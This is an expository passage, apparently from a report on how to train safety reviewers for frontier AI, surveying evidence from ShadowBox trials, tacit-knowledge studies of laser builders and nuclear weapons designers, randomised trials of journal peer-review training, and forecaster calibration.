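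Later work has mostly stopped at the same point. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review, found eight nursing studies that used the method. Five catalogued the cues nurses use, two described how complex their work is, and one looked at stress among managers. None was mainly a trial of training. More recently, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method to derive nursing student training requirements*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues used critical decision interviews and a survey seeking expert consensus to design simulation training in recognising sepsis in adults.

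### ShadowBox

Klein's later training method, ShadowBox, does have trials. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised it for a master's thesis in 2008, because he wanted to prepare firefighters for events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks that few of them would ever meet. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe the procedure:

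1. The trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points.
2. At each one the trainee ranks a few options, typically three to six, and writes down the reasons. The options may be actions, but they may also be goals to put first, cues to watch or information to seek.
3. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. If the experts disagreed, the trainee sees the minority view too.
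4. The trainee writes down what the experts noticed that he or she had not.

The experts contribute once, in advance, and any number of trainees can use the result. Klein and Borders think most of the learning comes from comparing reasons, and wanting to match the panel's ranking mainly keeps trainees interested.

Hintze tested the method on 29 New York State fire officers, all promoted to lieutenant within the previous year. All of them worked through four scenarios in a day, but only 14 saw the experts' answers. On the last scenario, those 14 scored 86.9 for closeness to the experts' rankings, compared with 73.6 for the other 15. Hintze did not adjust for how well the two groups had done at the start.

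Klein and Borders then adapted ShadowBox for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to teach soldiers to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. About 60 Marines took part in the first trial, and those who saw the experts' feedback matched the experts more closely by the end.

| | Marines with feedback | Marines without feedback | Army lieutenants with feedback |
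|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| Time taken | about 3 hours | about 3 hours | 47 minutes on average |
| Top choice matched the panel's, last scenario | 59% | 44% | 58% |
| Improved from first scenario to last | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Got worse | 8 | 17 | 10 |

The 15-percentage-point gap between the two groups of Marines is 0.63 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Each scenario had only three or four decision points, so the gap comes to about half a decision per Marine. Klein and Borders say they assigned the Marines at random at each base, but everyone in the feedback group came from Camp Lejeune, and all 15 Marines from Camp Pendleton were in the group without feedback. Klein and Borders found no difference in scores between the bases, but the split was still not cleanly random.

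The lieutenants, who used a tablet, scored 48% on their first scenario and 58% on their last. That trial is weaker evidence because it had no comparison group and everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so the last one may have been easier. Both researchers also had a stake in the outcome through ShadowBox LLC, which sells the method.

More recent reports describe larger programmes but measure less. ShadowBox's *Perceptual Skills Training for Student Nurses* describes an exercise in which 190 students in Texas watched a 90-second video of a cardiac emergency and clicked on whatever seemed important. Many were dismayed at how much they had missed that the experts had caught. One admitted missing that the patient needed CPR. The company reports the students' reflections but no later test of whether they missed less.

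In Scotland, Tallentire and colleagues ran more than 40 sessions for doctors about to take on more senior duties. Small groups watched a video of experienced doctors handling a case, stopped to discuss each step, and practised procedures on models. Most of the participants liked the sessions, and many found them less stressful than acting out an emergency in front of colleagues, although a few doubted that the video added anything to a seminar. The teachers noticed that participants were willing to criticise the expert on the screen, which is awkward to do when the expert is a colleague in the room. Reviewers need practice at that kind of criticism. However, the evidence consists only of comments from participants and teachers, and it doesn't show that anyone's decisions improved.

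### What agreement with a panel proves

All three trials scored trainees by how closely they matched an expert panel. A better match shows that people can pick up experts' priorities in a few hours without an expert present, but it is evidence of better judgment only if the panel is right.

Suppose trainees decide whether to accept or reject safety cases, and are as likely to agree with the panel when it is wrong as when it is right. If they agree with the panel a fraction *a* of the time, and the panel is right a fraction *p* of the time, they will be right a fraction *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) of the time. If a course raises their agreement from 60% to 90%, their accuracy rises from 56% to 74% when the panel is right 80% of the time, stays at 50% when the panel is right half the time, and falls from 48% to 42% when the panel is right 40% of the time. A course that measured only agreement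 with the panel would have the same results in all three cases.

Klein and Borders faced this problem when they chose their panel. They started with eight experienced military people and dropped five, whose answers did not reflect the aim of winning civilians' trust. The five had long combat experience overseas but had rarely worked cooperatively with civilians, an example of fractionated expertise, so dropping them was reasonable. But it also means the researchers knew what kind of answer they wanted before the panel gave it. Their idea of a good answer came from interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel, chosen because peers and supervisors thought they were good with civilians. If all eight panellists had stayed and the majority had set the answers, the same training might have taught Marines to be more intimidating.

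The panel's written reasons can be more useful than its rankings. Suppose an expert reviewer ranks a monitor's test results as weak evidence because the monitor's own engineers invented the test. A trainee can see that this is a good reason without knowing the expert's record. But if the reason is "this risk feels too high", the trainee has only the expert's record to judge it by. Klein and Borders read the trainees' reasons informally but did not score them.

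They call the link between matching the panel and doing the job well "uncertain", and say the next step is to measure performance at work. Random assignment alone doesn't establish that link. *A randomised controlled trial to test the effectiveness of decision training* describes a web-based course for novices who assess whether older or disabled people are fit to drive. The researchers modelled how experts weigh twelve cues, including the driver's behaviour and medical prognosis, and taught novices to weigh them the same way. Such a trial can show that novices' recommendations move towards the experts', but not that fewer of the drivers they pass will crash.

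Some trainers have measured results on the job. Chicago's police trained officers to guard against jumping to conclusions under stress, and the trained officers recorded 23% fewer uses of one category of force, according to *Unique program uses behavioral science to help train police* (UChicago News). Police use force often enough for researchers to count it, but accidents after a bad safety approval are too rare, so a trial of reviewer training would have to count the real flaws that reviewers find.

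### What the method needs

Both the interviews and ShadowBox pass on skill that somebody already has, so both require a way to tell who has it. Kahneman and Klein think colleagues' opinions are a fair guide if they reflect real success. Firefighters can say that a fire would have spread less under another captain because they saw how far it spread. Nurses find out within days whether a baby was ill.

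Reviewers' colleagues rarely find out which approvals were mistakes, so they may admire whoever writes the longest reports or has been there the longest. A course built on that person's habits would pass on the bad habits too.

The method should work better for the parts of a review where reviewers soon learn whether they were right. An interviewer could ask a reviewer to recall a suspected gap that a test later confirmed, one that turned out to be nothing, and one that the reviewer missed and someone else found. The outcome of each case is known, and together the answers might yield something like Militello's table, listing the combinations of small oddities that made the reviewer look harder. Judgments of overall risk rarely have such clear outcomes. It is also hard to find enough experienced reviewers to interview in frontier AI.

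## Laser builders and weapons designers: learning from person to person

An interviewer can recover only what an expert manages to put into words. The idea that scientists also rely on tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. For example, he noted that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. If reviewers' judgment is like this, newcomers can't get it from reading and have to spend time with people who already have it. Sociologists have tested that idea by tracking how skills pass between laboratories and between generations.

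### Kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell others but don't. They may want to keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or not have noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes only from belonging to a community. A cyclist in heavy traffic needs it to judge which drivers will give way, and may have to learn it again in another city. Taber, reviewing the book, explains that Collins locates collective tacit knowledge in society rather than in any one person.

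Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, describe bodily skill as what scientists need to build or handle their equipment. It probably matters little to a reviewer who reads documents. A reviewer who runs tests may need some, but much less than someone who builds lasers.

Relational knowledge must be common in safety review. In the invented case of the company's AI agent, the engineers may all know that their monitor restarts every night but never think to write it down. An experienced reviewer may always check who designed a test without mentioning the habit to a trainee. Once somebody notices this kind of knowledge, an instructor can include it in a course.

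Collective knowledge is harder to teach that way. What other reviewers accept partly determines how much doubt is tolerable and which defeaters a reviewer can dismiss in a sentence. A written standard can give a rule for this, but people still have to agree on how to apply it to unforeseen cases.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, two years after first operating one. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He chose this device partly because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

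Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Articles were mostly useful for finding out who had done what. The laboratories that succeeded had each learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, someone worked temporarily in another laboratory.

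Many laboratories still failed after a visit and had to go back or phone with more questions, partly because the people they were learning from did not fully understand why their own lasers worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what a visitor could pick up. A circuit diagram shows that a large capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not where to put it. Someone working from the diagram would naturally set this heavy object on the bench, and the lead would then be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

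Contact could also teach people what didn't matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Similarly, a new reviewer who can't tell a harmless gap from a serious one will waste a developer's time on the harmless ones.

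It is less clear that good written instructions would have failed. Scientists wrote the early articles mainly to establish that they had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that published work was never enough for anyone else to build the device. A much more detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers, came out later. One American laboratory was trying to follow it when Collins wrote, but it began by phoning the authors to check a measurement. Collins didn't yet know whether the laboratory would succeed. He also acknowledged that a new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well.

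The capacitor example supports the case for teaching in one respect. Physicists needed a visit to learn where the capacitor went, but afterwards anyone could have written "keep the lead short" in a manual. At least some of what one generation takes years to discover can be put on a checklist for the next, though this can still be slow. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a Russian measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. Western scientists tried for years to repeat the measurement and succeeded only in 1999, about 20 years after the Russians. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

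### Weapons designers and the end of testing

Laser builders found out quickly whether they had learned the skill. American nuclear weapons designers also had a decisive test until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. By then, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had interviewed many of them for a study published in 1995 and reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They spoke to nearly 50 current or retired members of the weapons laboratories and asked only about unclassified matters, mainly how designers worked and what kind of knowledge they used.

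The designers relied heavily on computer models but thought they also needed judgment, by which they meant a feel for what would work and for when to trust the model. One had tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook but gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic." According to the interviewees, a new designer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the whole country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

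Younger designers learned by working alongside senior ones, who checked their simulations and their interpretations of experiments. Nothing went into production without extensive review by colleagues. The criticism could be fierce, and one designer recalled seeing men in tears over the reaction to their proposals.

Tests limited the authority of these senior designers, because people could argue about why a test had failed but seldom about whether it had. The wiser designers knew that a success was less informative, since a model could give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Even so, designers who predicted a test's result learned something from it that they couldn't have learned from an admired colleague's approval.

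An earlier testing moratorium, which began in 1958 and lasted three years, suggests what happens without such feedback. Older interviewees remembered that designers depended more on their computer programs and became more confident in the results, especially as some senior people left. One recalled that young designers "really believe" their calculations once the "old timers" have gone. When testing resumed, the test results badly shook this confidence. The interviewees' account fits the finding that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, but it relies on memories some 30 years old.

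Some designers also worried that people would keep approving weapons after losing the skill to justify their approvals, and that nobody would be able to tell. In 1993 Los Alamos, the oldest American weapons laboratory, brought together 22 of its leading current and former staff. One feared that too many people would be willing to certify weapons on very little data. Another expected plenty of volunteers, particularly among people certifying their own designs or hoping to please someone in Washington.

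MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge could die out if no new generation practised it. They recognised that their interviewees had an interest in saying so, because some were campaigning against a test ban and all belonged to an elite whose jobs were at risk. The interviews are good evidence of how designers believed they had learned, but weaker evidence that nobody could have learned faster, since the laboratories had no reason to try another method while testing continued.

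### Training successors without tests

In 1996 Los Alamos set up the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, or TITANS, a course that *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025) describes in the laboratory's own magazine. Ten to 15 staff spend up to 20 hours a week on it for three years. They learn to estimate the answer before they run a simulation and to ask how they would know whether the result is right. In the last year each student writes a thesis on a current or possible future problem with a weapon and defends it before a panel, which passes or fails the student.

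The anthropologist Laura McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos and watched some of the classes in 1999. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), she reports that senior designers mixed their technical lessons with stories about brilliant solutions and embarrassing failures. A young designer working closely with two of them told her, "I'm learning the lore." He meant the ways of doing things that the community approved and disapproved of. McNamara thought the course mattered beyond its technical content because it made newcomers feel part of a community and responsible for its work.

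Los Alamos also tried to keep the results of old tests usable. McNamara watched a retired employee annotate data from a test in the 1980s. He explained that many things could affect the quality of the data, and that someone who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them. McNamara doubted that archives could preserve expertise by themselves, because a document loses much of its meaning when nobody is doing the work that produced it. But old results are very useful for training, because an instructor can ask a trainee to predict the result of a test and then reveal it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022) says it uses experimental data to check designers' judgment and train the next generation, though the experiments it can still do are much narrower than a full test.

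Review by a rival laboratory also became more important. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, had competed for decades to design warheads. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) called a nuclear test in some sense the ultimate peer review, and found that after tests ended, the laboratories had to rely much more on expert reviewers, their own and each other's. A rival has the knowledge to find a mistake and good reason to look for one, but it may share blind spots with the designers because both laboratories developed their judgment in the same testing programme.

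The National Academies did not think reviewing was enough to keep designers skilled. According to Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* (2015), their panel found that designers had been unable to use all their skills since full design competitions stopped in 1992. The panel recommended new competitions in which the laboratories would go as far as building prototypes. *Physicists Present Divergent Views on Need for Nuclear Weapon Design Competitions* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that physicists at a congressional hearing disagreed about whether the competitions were necessary.

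It is hard to say how well any of this has worked. McNamara found that by 2006 many of the most experienced designers had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal, and the laboratories seemed to be replacing their specialists successfully. She published this through Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories. Her evidence shows that the community survived and that outsiders still trusted it, but not that its judgments were right. Neither she nor Laird compares TITANS graduates with similar staff who didn't take the course.

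A senior designer asked McNamara, "Now who certifies the experts, and in the future, who will certify their replacements?" He noted that lawyers and doctors have professional exams, while weapons designers had relied on nuclear tests to show who was good. The TITANS panel is a partial substitute. Its early members could draw on their own experience of testing, but that generation is retiring, and later panels will increasingly consist of people an earlier panel passed.

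### Does a reviewer need to have built one?

If tacit knowledge comes only from practice, a reviewer who has never built or run an AI system may be unable to judge one. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans think practice is not always necessary. They argue that someone can acquire what they call interactional expertise by talking with practitioners long enough to become fluent in the language of their field. Such a person can't do the work but can discuss it, and judge technical questions about it, much as a practitioner would.

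Collins based this partly on his own experience. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he stayed in contact with the field for more than 40 years without working as a physicist (Collins, 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*). The idea also fits his general view that people acquire expertise by living among experts, much as they learn their native language (Collins, 2016, *Studies of Expertise and Experience*).

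He and Evans test the claim with an imitation game, adapted from the parlour game that also inspired the Turing test. A judge puts open-ended questions to a practitioner and to someone who has only talked with practitioners, then tries to tell which is which. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges in one experiment could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal sight by talking to them about colour. This makes sense, because colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours.

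Collins passed a test on gravitational waves in the mid-2000s and later took a harder one. For the second test, a physicist at Cardiff University set eight technical questions, which Collins answered along with gravitational-wave physicists, other physicists and other sociologists. Collins scored about as well as the gravitational-wave physicists and much better than the other groups. He also marked the answers, and his marks were much closer to the gravitational-wave physicists' marks than the other groups' were. The marking result is more relevant to safety review, since reviewing is more like marking answers than writing them.

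The evidence is still thin, because the gravitational-wave result concerns one person, who invented the theory he was testing and had been immersed in the field for decades. Few reviewers could spend that long, so even if Collins is right, learning through conversation may be no quicker than an apprenticeship. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, raises the question of what it means to learn the language of a way of life that one can't fully take part in. Someone fluent in that language might know what physicists say about a faulty detector but be unable to recognise one.

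The game also leaves out the part of a review that seems hardest to learn. Its questions show the player where to look, while a reviewer has to notice unprompted that a safety case never mentions error reports. A player whose marks match the physicists' has shown only that he agrees with them, and the same is true of trainees who match a ShadowBox panel. Gravitational-wave physicists are probably a reliable standard on questions about their own field, but we can't yet assume the same of frontier AI reviewers.

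In Collins's laser study, builders told him of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made a working laser. This doesn't necessarily contradict him, because the learners were trying to build a laser, not to judge whether somebody else's description of one was sound. A person may be able to judge a skill they lack, as when someone who can't play the violin hears that a violinist is out of tune.

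The same study gives a better reason to include some reviewers who have built such systems. Some laser scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor wouldn't think to ask about many of the important details. A developer can do the same to a reviewer, deliberately or not. Someone who has built a monitor might know to ask whether it was running throughout the test, or what the engineers changed the week before.

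A reviewer can learn some of these questions by spending time with people who run monitors, and a team can include one member who has built a monitor. The evidence doesn't justify requiring every reviewer to have built frontier AI systems. Such a rule would also leave very few candidates, most of whom would have worked for the developers they were reviewing.

### What an apprentice gets

In an apprenticeship, a master usually passes on cues, corrects the apprentice's work, and shows what the community accepts as good enough. A training programme could provide each of these separately.

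Cues are the part of an expert's skill that others can most easily identify and teach. One observant visitor was enough to notice the position of the capacitor, and interviewers got many of the neonatal nurses' cues into a course. The cues still to be found are those nobody has thought to mention. A trainee who sits beside an experienced reviewer can ask why she stopped at a particular page, and the reviewer may not have known she had a reason until someone asked. A few weeks together on varied cases might bring out more of these cues than years on similar ones, though nobody seems to have tested that on reviewers.

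Correcting someone's judgment requires a reliable source for the right answer. Senior designers could correct a junior's simulation because tests had repeatedly shown them their own mistakes. A trainee reviewer can be corrected in the same way by a case with planted flaws or an experiment that shows whether a leak is possible. A master is more flexible, since he can comment on a half-finished argument or an objection that no instructor planned for. But he is no better able than an instructor to correct a judgment of overall risk, and frontier AI has few masters of any kind.

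Standards are the hardest to learn alone because they depend on what other people accept. Designers learned them from stories, from fierce reviews and from seeing which proposals failed. Reviewers could learn some of them by reading past decisions and the reasons for them, or by judging the same case separately and arguing about where they differ. But a community can teach a bad standard as effectively as a good one. If reviewers gradually accept weaker evidence, as the designers at Los Alamos feared their successors would, apprentices will learn to accept it too, and senior reviewers will see nothing to correct.

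## Journal reviewers and forecasters: trials of training

Medical journals have tested training by choosing at random which reviewers to train, then comparing their reviews with those of untrained reviewers. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on weapons designers.

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks a few researchers who had no part in the work to look for flaws and recommend whether to publish it. Safety reviewers do a similar job. In both cases, an outsider reads an argument written to persuade, decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and tries to think of what the argument leaves out. Like safety reviewers, journal reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. But a safety reviewer may have weeks, while journal reviewers in the largest training trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the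 quality of peer review* (2016), a meta-analysis of such trials.

### Planted errors at the BMJ

That trial took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published papers, each about a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put 14 errors into each, nine of them major.

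Of 1,256 reviewers, 609 agreed to take part. They all reviewed the first paper without training. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial, another received a self-taught package based on the same material, and a control group received nothing. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

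Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, with little difference between the groups (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect...*). The table shows how many they found after the training.

| Group | Major errors found in the second paper | Major errors found in the third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
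| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error in the second paper, and the package worked at least as well as the workshop. By the third paper, the gap between trained and untrained reviewers was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' first scores and for multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more than the trained groups, which also found slightly more errors than before. The third paper may have been easier, and weaker reviewers had dropped out, so the trial can't show whether the effect of training wore off.

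Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, interprets the later result more favourably. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. Reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, figures that apparently come from the third paper. Cochrane has little confidence in the conclusion, which comes from a single trial.

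Even the trained reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with less than 40% of the rest. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular not to rely on reviewers to notice errors about a study's context. The same weakness would be serious in a safety reviewer, because a safety case is valid only for a stated use and setting.

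Error counts can understate how good a reviewer is. In a 2015 letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist who had taken part in an earlier BMJ test recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted. That review would have scored three out of eight, though it was a sensible response to a hopeless paper.

Trained reviewers were also more likely to reach the right verdict, which was rejection for every test paper. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Because the test included no sound papers, some of this difference may only mean that training made reviewers harsher. But the trained reviewers also found more errors, which suggests that harshness doesn't explain all of it.

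After the workshop, 81% of the reviewers who answered expected to write better reviews. But editors who scored the reviews from 1 to 5 saw a gain of at most 0.29 points over the control group, and Schroter and colleagues had decided beforehand that anything below 0.4 would be too small to matter.

This is the best evidence that reviewers can be taught to find more real flaws than comparable untrained people, at least for a few months. It is also evidence that one day of teaching doesn't achieve much. The course taught reviewers to appraise randomised trials, and the test papers reported randomised trials, so the gain might have been smaller on another kind of study.

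### A mentor for new reviewers

Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, tried something closer to an apprenticeship. Between 2006 and 2010, they randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to receive the journal's usual written materials, either alone or with a mentor from the journal's top 5% of reviewers. A mentor also reviewed each of the first three papers a newcomer reviewed, and the two were supposed to discuss each paper by phone or email.

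Across all their reviews, the 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 on the journal's five-point scale and the 22 others averaged 3.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.6, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful gain. Reviewers didn't improve with experience either, and scores in both groups gradually fell. The scores were editors' opinions of how useful each review was, and a clear, courteous and useful review could presumably still miss the worst flaw in the paper.

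The trial provides little evidence about real apprenticeship, because mentors and newcomers had so little contact. They were in touch an average of 2.6 times over the three papers, and four newcomers never contacted their mentors. Nobody trained the mentors or observed what they did. The control group also received other reviewers' comments and the editor's decision on each paper, so the trial tested only what a mentor adds to that feedback.

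Houry and colleagues suspect that people need much more detailed feedback soon after doing the work, and a chance to try again quickly. Journals usually give reviewers brief comments long after they have stopped thinking about the paper. The explanation is plausible but untested. The same journal had already tried sending reviewers written feedback with the editor's score and running popular workshops, but neither improved later reviews.

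Teaching people about research methods may not make them better at appraising studies. Houry and colleagues describe a trial in which a half-day workshop raised practitioners' knowledge scores but did not improve their ability to appraise a study's methods. They also cite a review of journal clubs, where doctors meet to discuss papers, that found the same pattern. Both findings fit the distinction between knowing the review method and having the judgment to apply it.

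Editors also can't easily pick good reviewers by their credentials. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in critical appraisal or statistics did not predict better reviews. But Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked longer training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. A regulator hiring safety reviewers would do better to test candidates than to rely on seniority.

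### Longer courses and recent trials

Cochrane found only ten randomised trials of reviewer training up to April 2022 and concluded that training may lead to little or no improvement. The evidence is weak and narrow. Four of the five comparisons in the 2016 meta-analysis came from *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and the other from the BMJ, so much of the pessimism about training comes from brief efforts at two journals. One trial in the Cochrane review gave grant reviewers individual feedback on their scoring, and it made little difference to how well they agreed with one another. But the trial involved only 41 people, and agreement doesn't show that the scores were accurate.

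Training seems to work better for narrow tasks with clear answers. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), trained newcomers used an online tool to check whether reports of about 120 randomised trials included the information they should, and were more accurate than the journals' usual review process. The study can't separate the effects of the training and the tool. According to Cochrane, just emailing reviewers a reminder to use a checklist probably makes little or no difference, so it may help to assign someone to complete the checklist.

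In *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality*, Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer course on doctoral students in Berlin. Over about 18 weeks, students had 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, where groups of four or five worked with an experienced editor to review papers under consideration at the BMJ. Each student also reviewed one paper alone before the course and another afterwards. Two BMJ editors scored these reviews without knowing which came first.

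The average score of the 78 students who finished rose from 3.47 to 3.83. Forty-six students improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 got worse. There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from other things the students learned that term. In the earlier BMJ trial, untrained reviewers who completed all three reviews improved by 0.17 points on a related measure. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) studied 55 people before and after two mentored reviews, also without a control group.

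The Berlin students' confidence in their ability to review rose from 2.5 to 3.9, also on a five-point scale. The editors saw a much smaller change in the students' work, although the two scales measure different things. A safety reviewer whose confidence grew faster than their skill could become less well calibrated. The journal's own reviewers still did better, with 30% of their reviews earning the top mark compared with 6% of the students'. But the BMJ chooses its reviewers, and may invite back those who did well, so the gap doesn't show that experience made them better.

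The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering built a course around deliberate practice, described in *The ICSE 2026 Shadow PC* (Kästner, Hilton and colleagues, 2026). Trainees began with two papers, one that the conference had already accepted and one rejected paper to which the organisers had added more flaws. They wrote their reviews before seeing any guidance, then revised them with a checklist and compared them with experts' comments. The organisers included the accepted paper to stop trainees from attacking everything. Trainees then reviewed real submissions and criticised each other's reviews, without influencing the conference's decisions.

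Of the 183 people who started, 102 finished, and almost all of the 35 who answered a survey would recommend the course. The trainees rejected 65 of the 95 papers that the main committee rejected (68%) and 12 of the 21 that it accepted or sent back for major revision (57%), so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The committee's decisions are not a perfect standard, since two independent committees at the AI conference NeurIPS disagreed on about a quarter of papers in a 2014 experiment. There was also no untrained group to compare them with, so the trainees might have done even worse without the course.

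Quick feedback can change what reviewers write. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, another AI conference. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system of language models pointed out vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered. Reviewers revised about 27% of the reviews that received these comments, compared with 9% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. But the designers had told the system not to suggest new points, and the trial did not measure whether reviewers found more errors or wrote a better review the next time.

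### Forecasters who find out the answer

Political forecasters face similar uncertainty to reviewers, but they eventually learn what happened. From 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored tournaments in which five university-based teams gave probabilities for political and economic events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters.

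The tournaments used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. An outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will fall by the end of the year, and therefore a 30% chance that it will survive:

- If it falls, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18.
- If it survives, the score is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.98.

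Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. One result proves very little, so organisers average the scores over many questions.

The score penalizes overconfidence heavily. People who say they are 90% sure but are right only 70% of the time, as Larrick and Feiler found to be typical, would average 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, no better than someone who knew nothing and always said 50%. If they said 70% instead, they would average 0.42 without knowing anything more about politics.

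Mellers and colleagues explain that the training taught forecasters to avoid common biases, to start from how often similar events had happened before, and to average multiple estimates. A safety reviewer could use the same habits, for example by checking how often similar claims about monitors have turned out to be true before accepting that a monitor catches every leak.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group over four yearly tournaments. The repeated result is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that the effect of one lesson lasted four years. The effect could also have faded somewhat during a tournament without this showing in the average. Practice and cognitive ability also contributed to accuracy, and Chang and colleagues think more intensive training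 could achieve more.

An improvement of this size doesn't require much new insight. If the overconfident people in the example said 85% instead of 90%, and were still right 70% of the time, their average score would go from 0.50 to 0.465, a 7% improvement. The training may have helped forecasters mainly by making them more cautious. More caution would improve a reviewer's calibration but wouldn't help the reviewer notice a hazard missing from a safety case.

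Some people were also better forecasters than others. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years, and found that skill was surprisingly consistent. The better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Forecasters who were trained or worked in teams that shared information also tended to do better. An organisation could similarly find out which reviewers are best calibrated by asking them how likely a suspected leak is to be real before engineers test it.

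### Weighting experts by their test results

Scores on past questions can also help decide whose estimate to trust when nobody knows the answer. Roger Cooke developed a procedure for this in the late 1980s, which he calls the Classical Model, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear safety, volcanoes and sea-level rise. It works as follows:

1. The organisers ask each expert questions from the expert's own field, often about ten, to which they know the answers or soon will.
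2. For each question, the expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The organisers score how well the answers fit the expert's stated uncertainty, and how narrow the ranges are.
4. They multiply the two scores and give experts with higher results more weight on the question they actually want to answer.

An expert's ranges should contain about nine of ten true values. If they contain only four, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests. An expert could capture every true value by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones.

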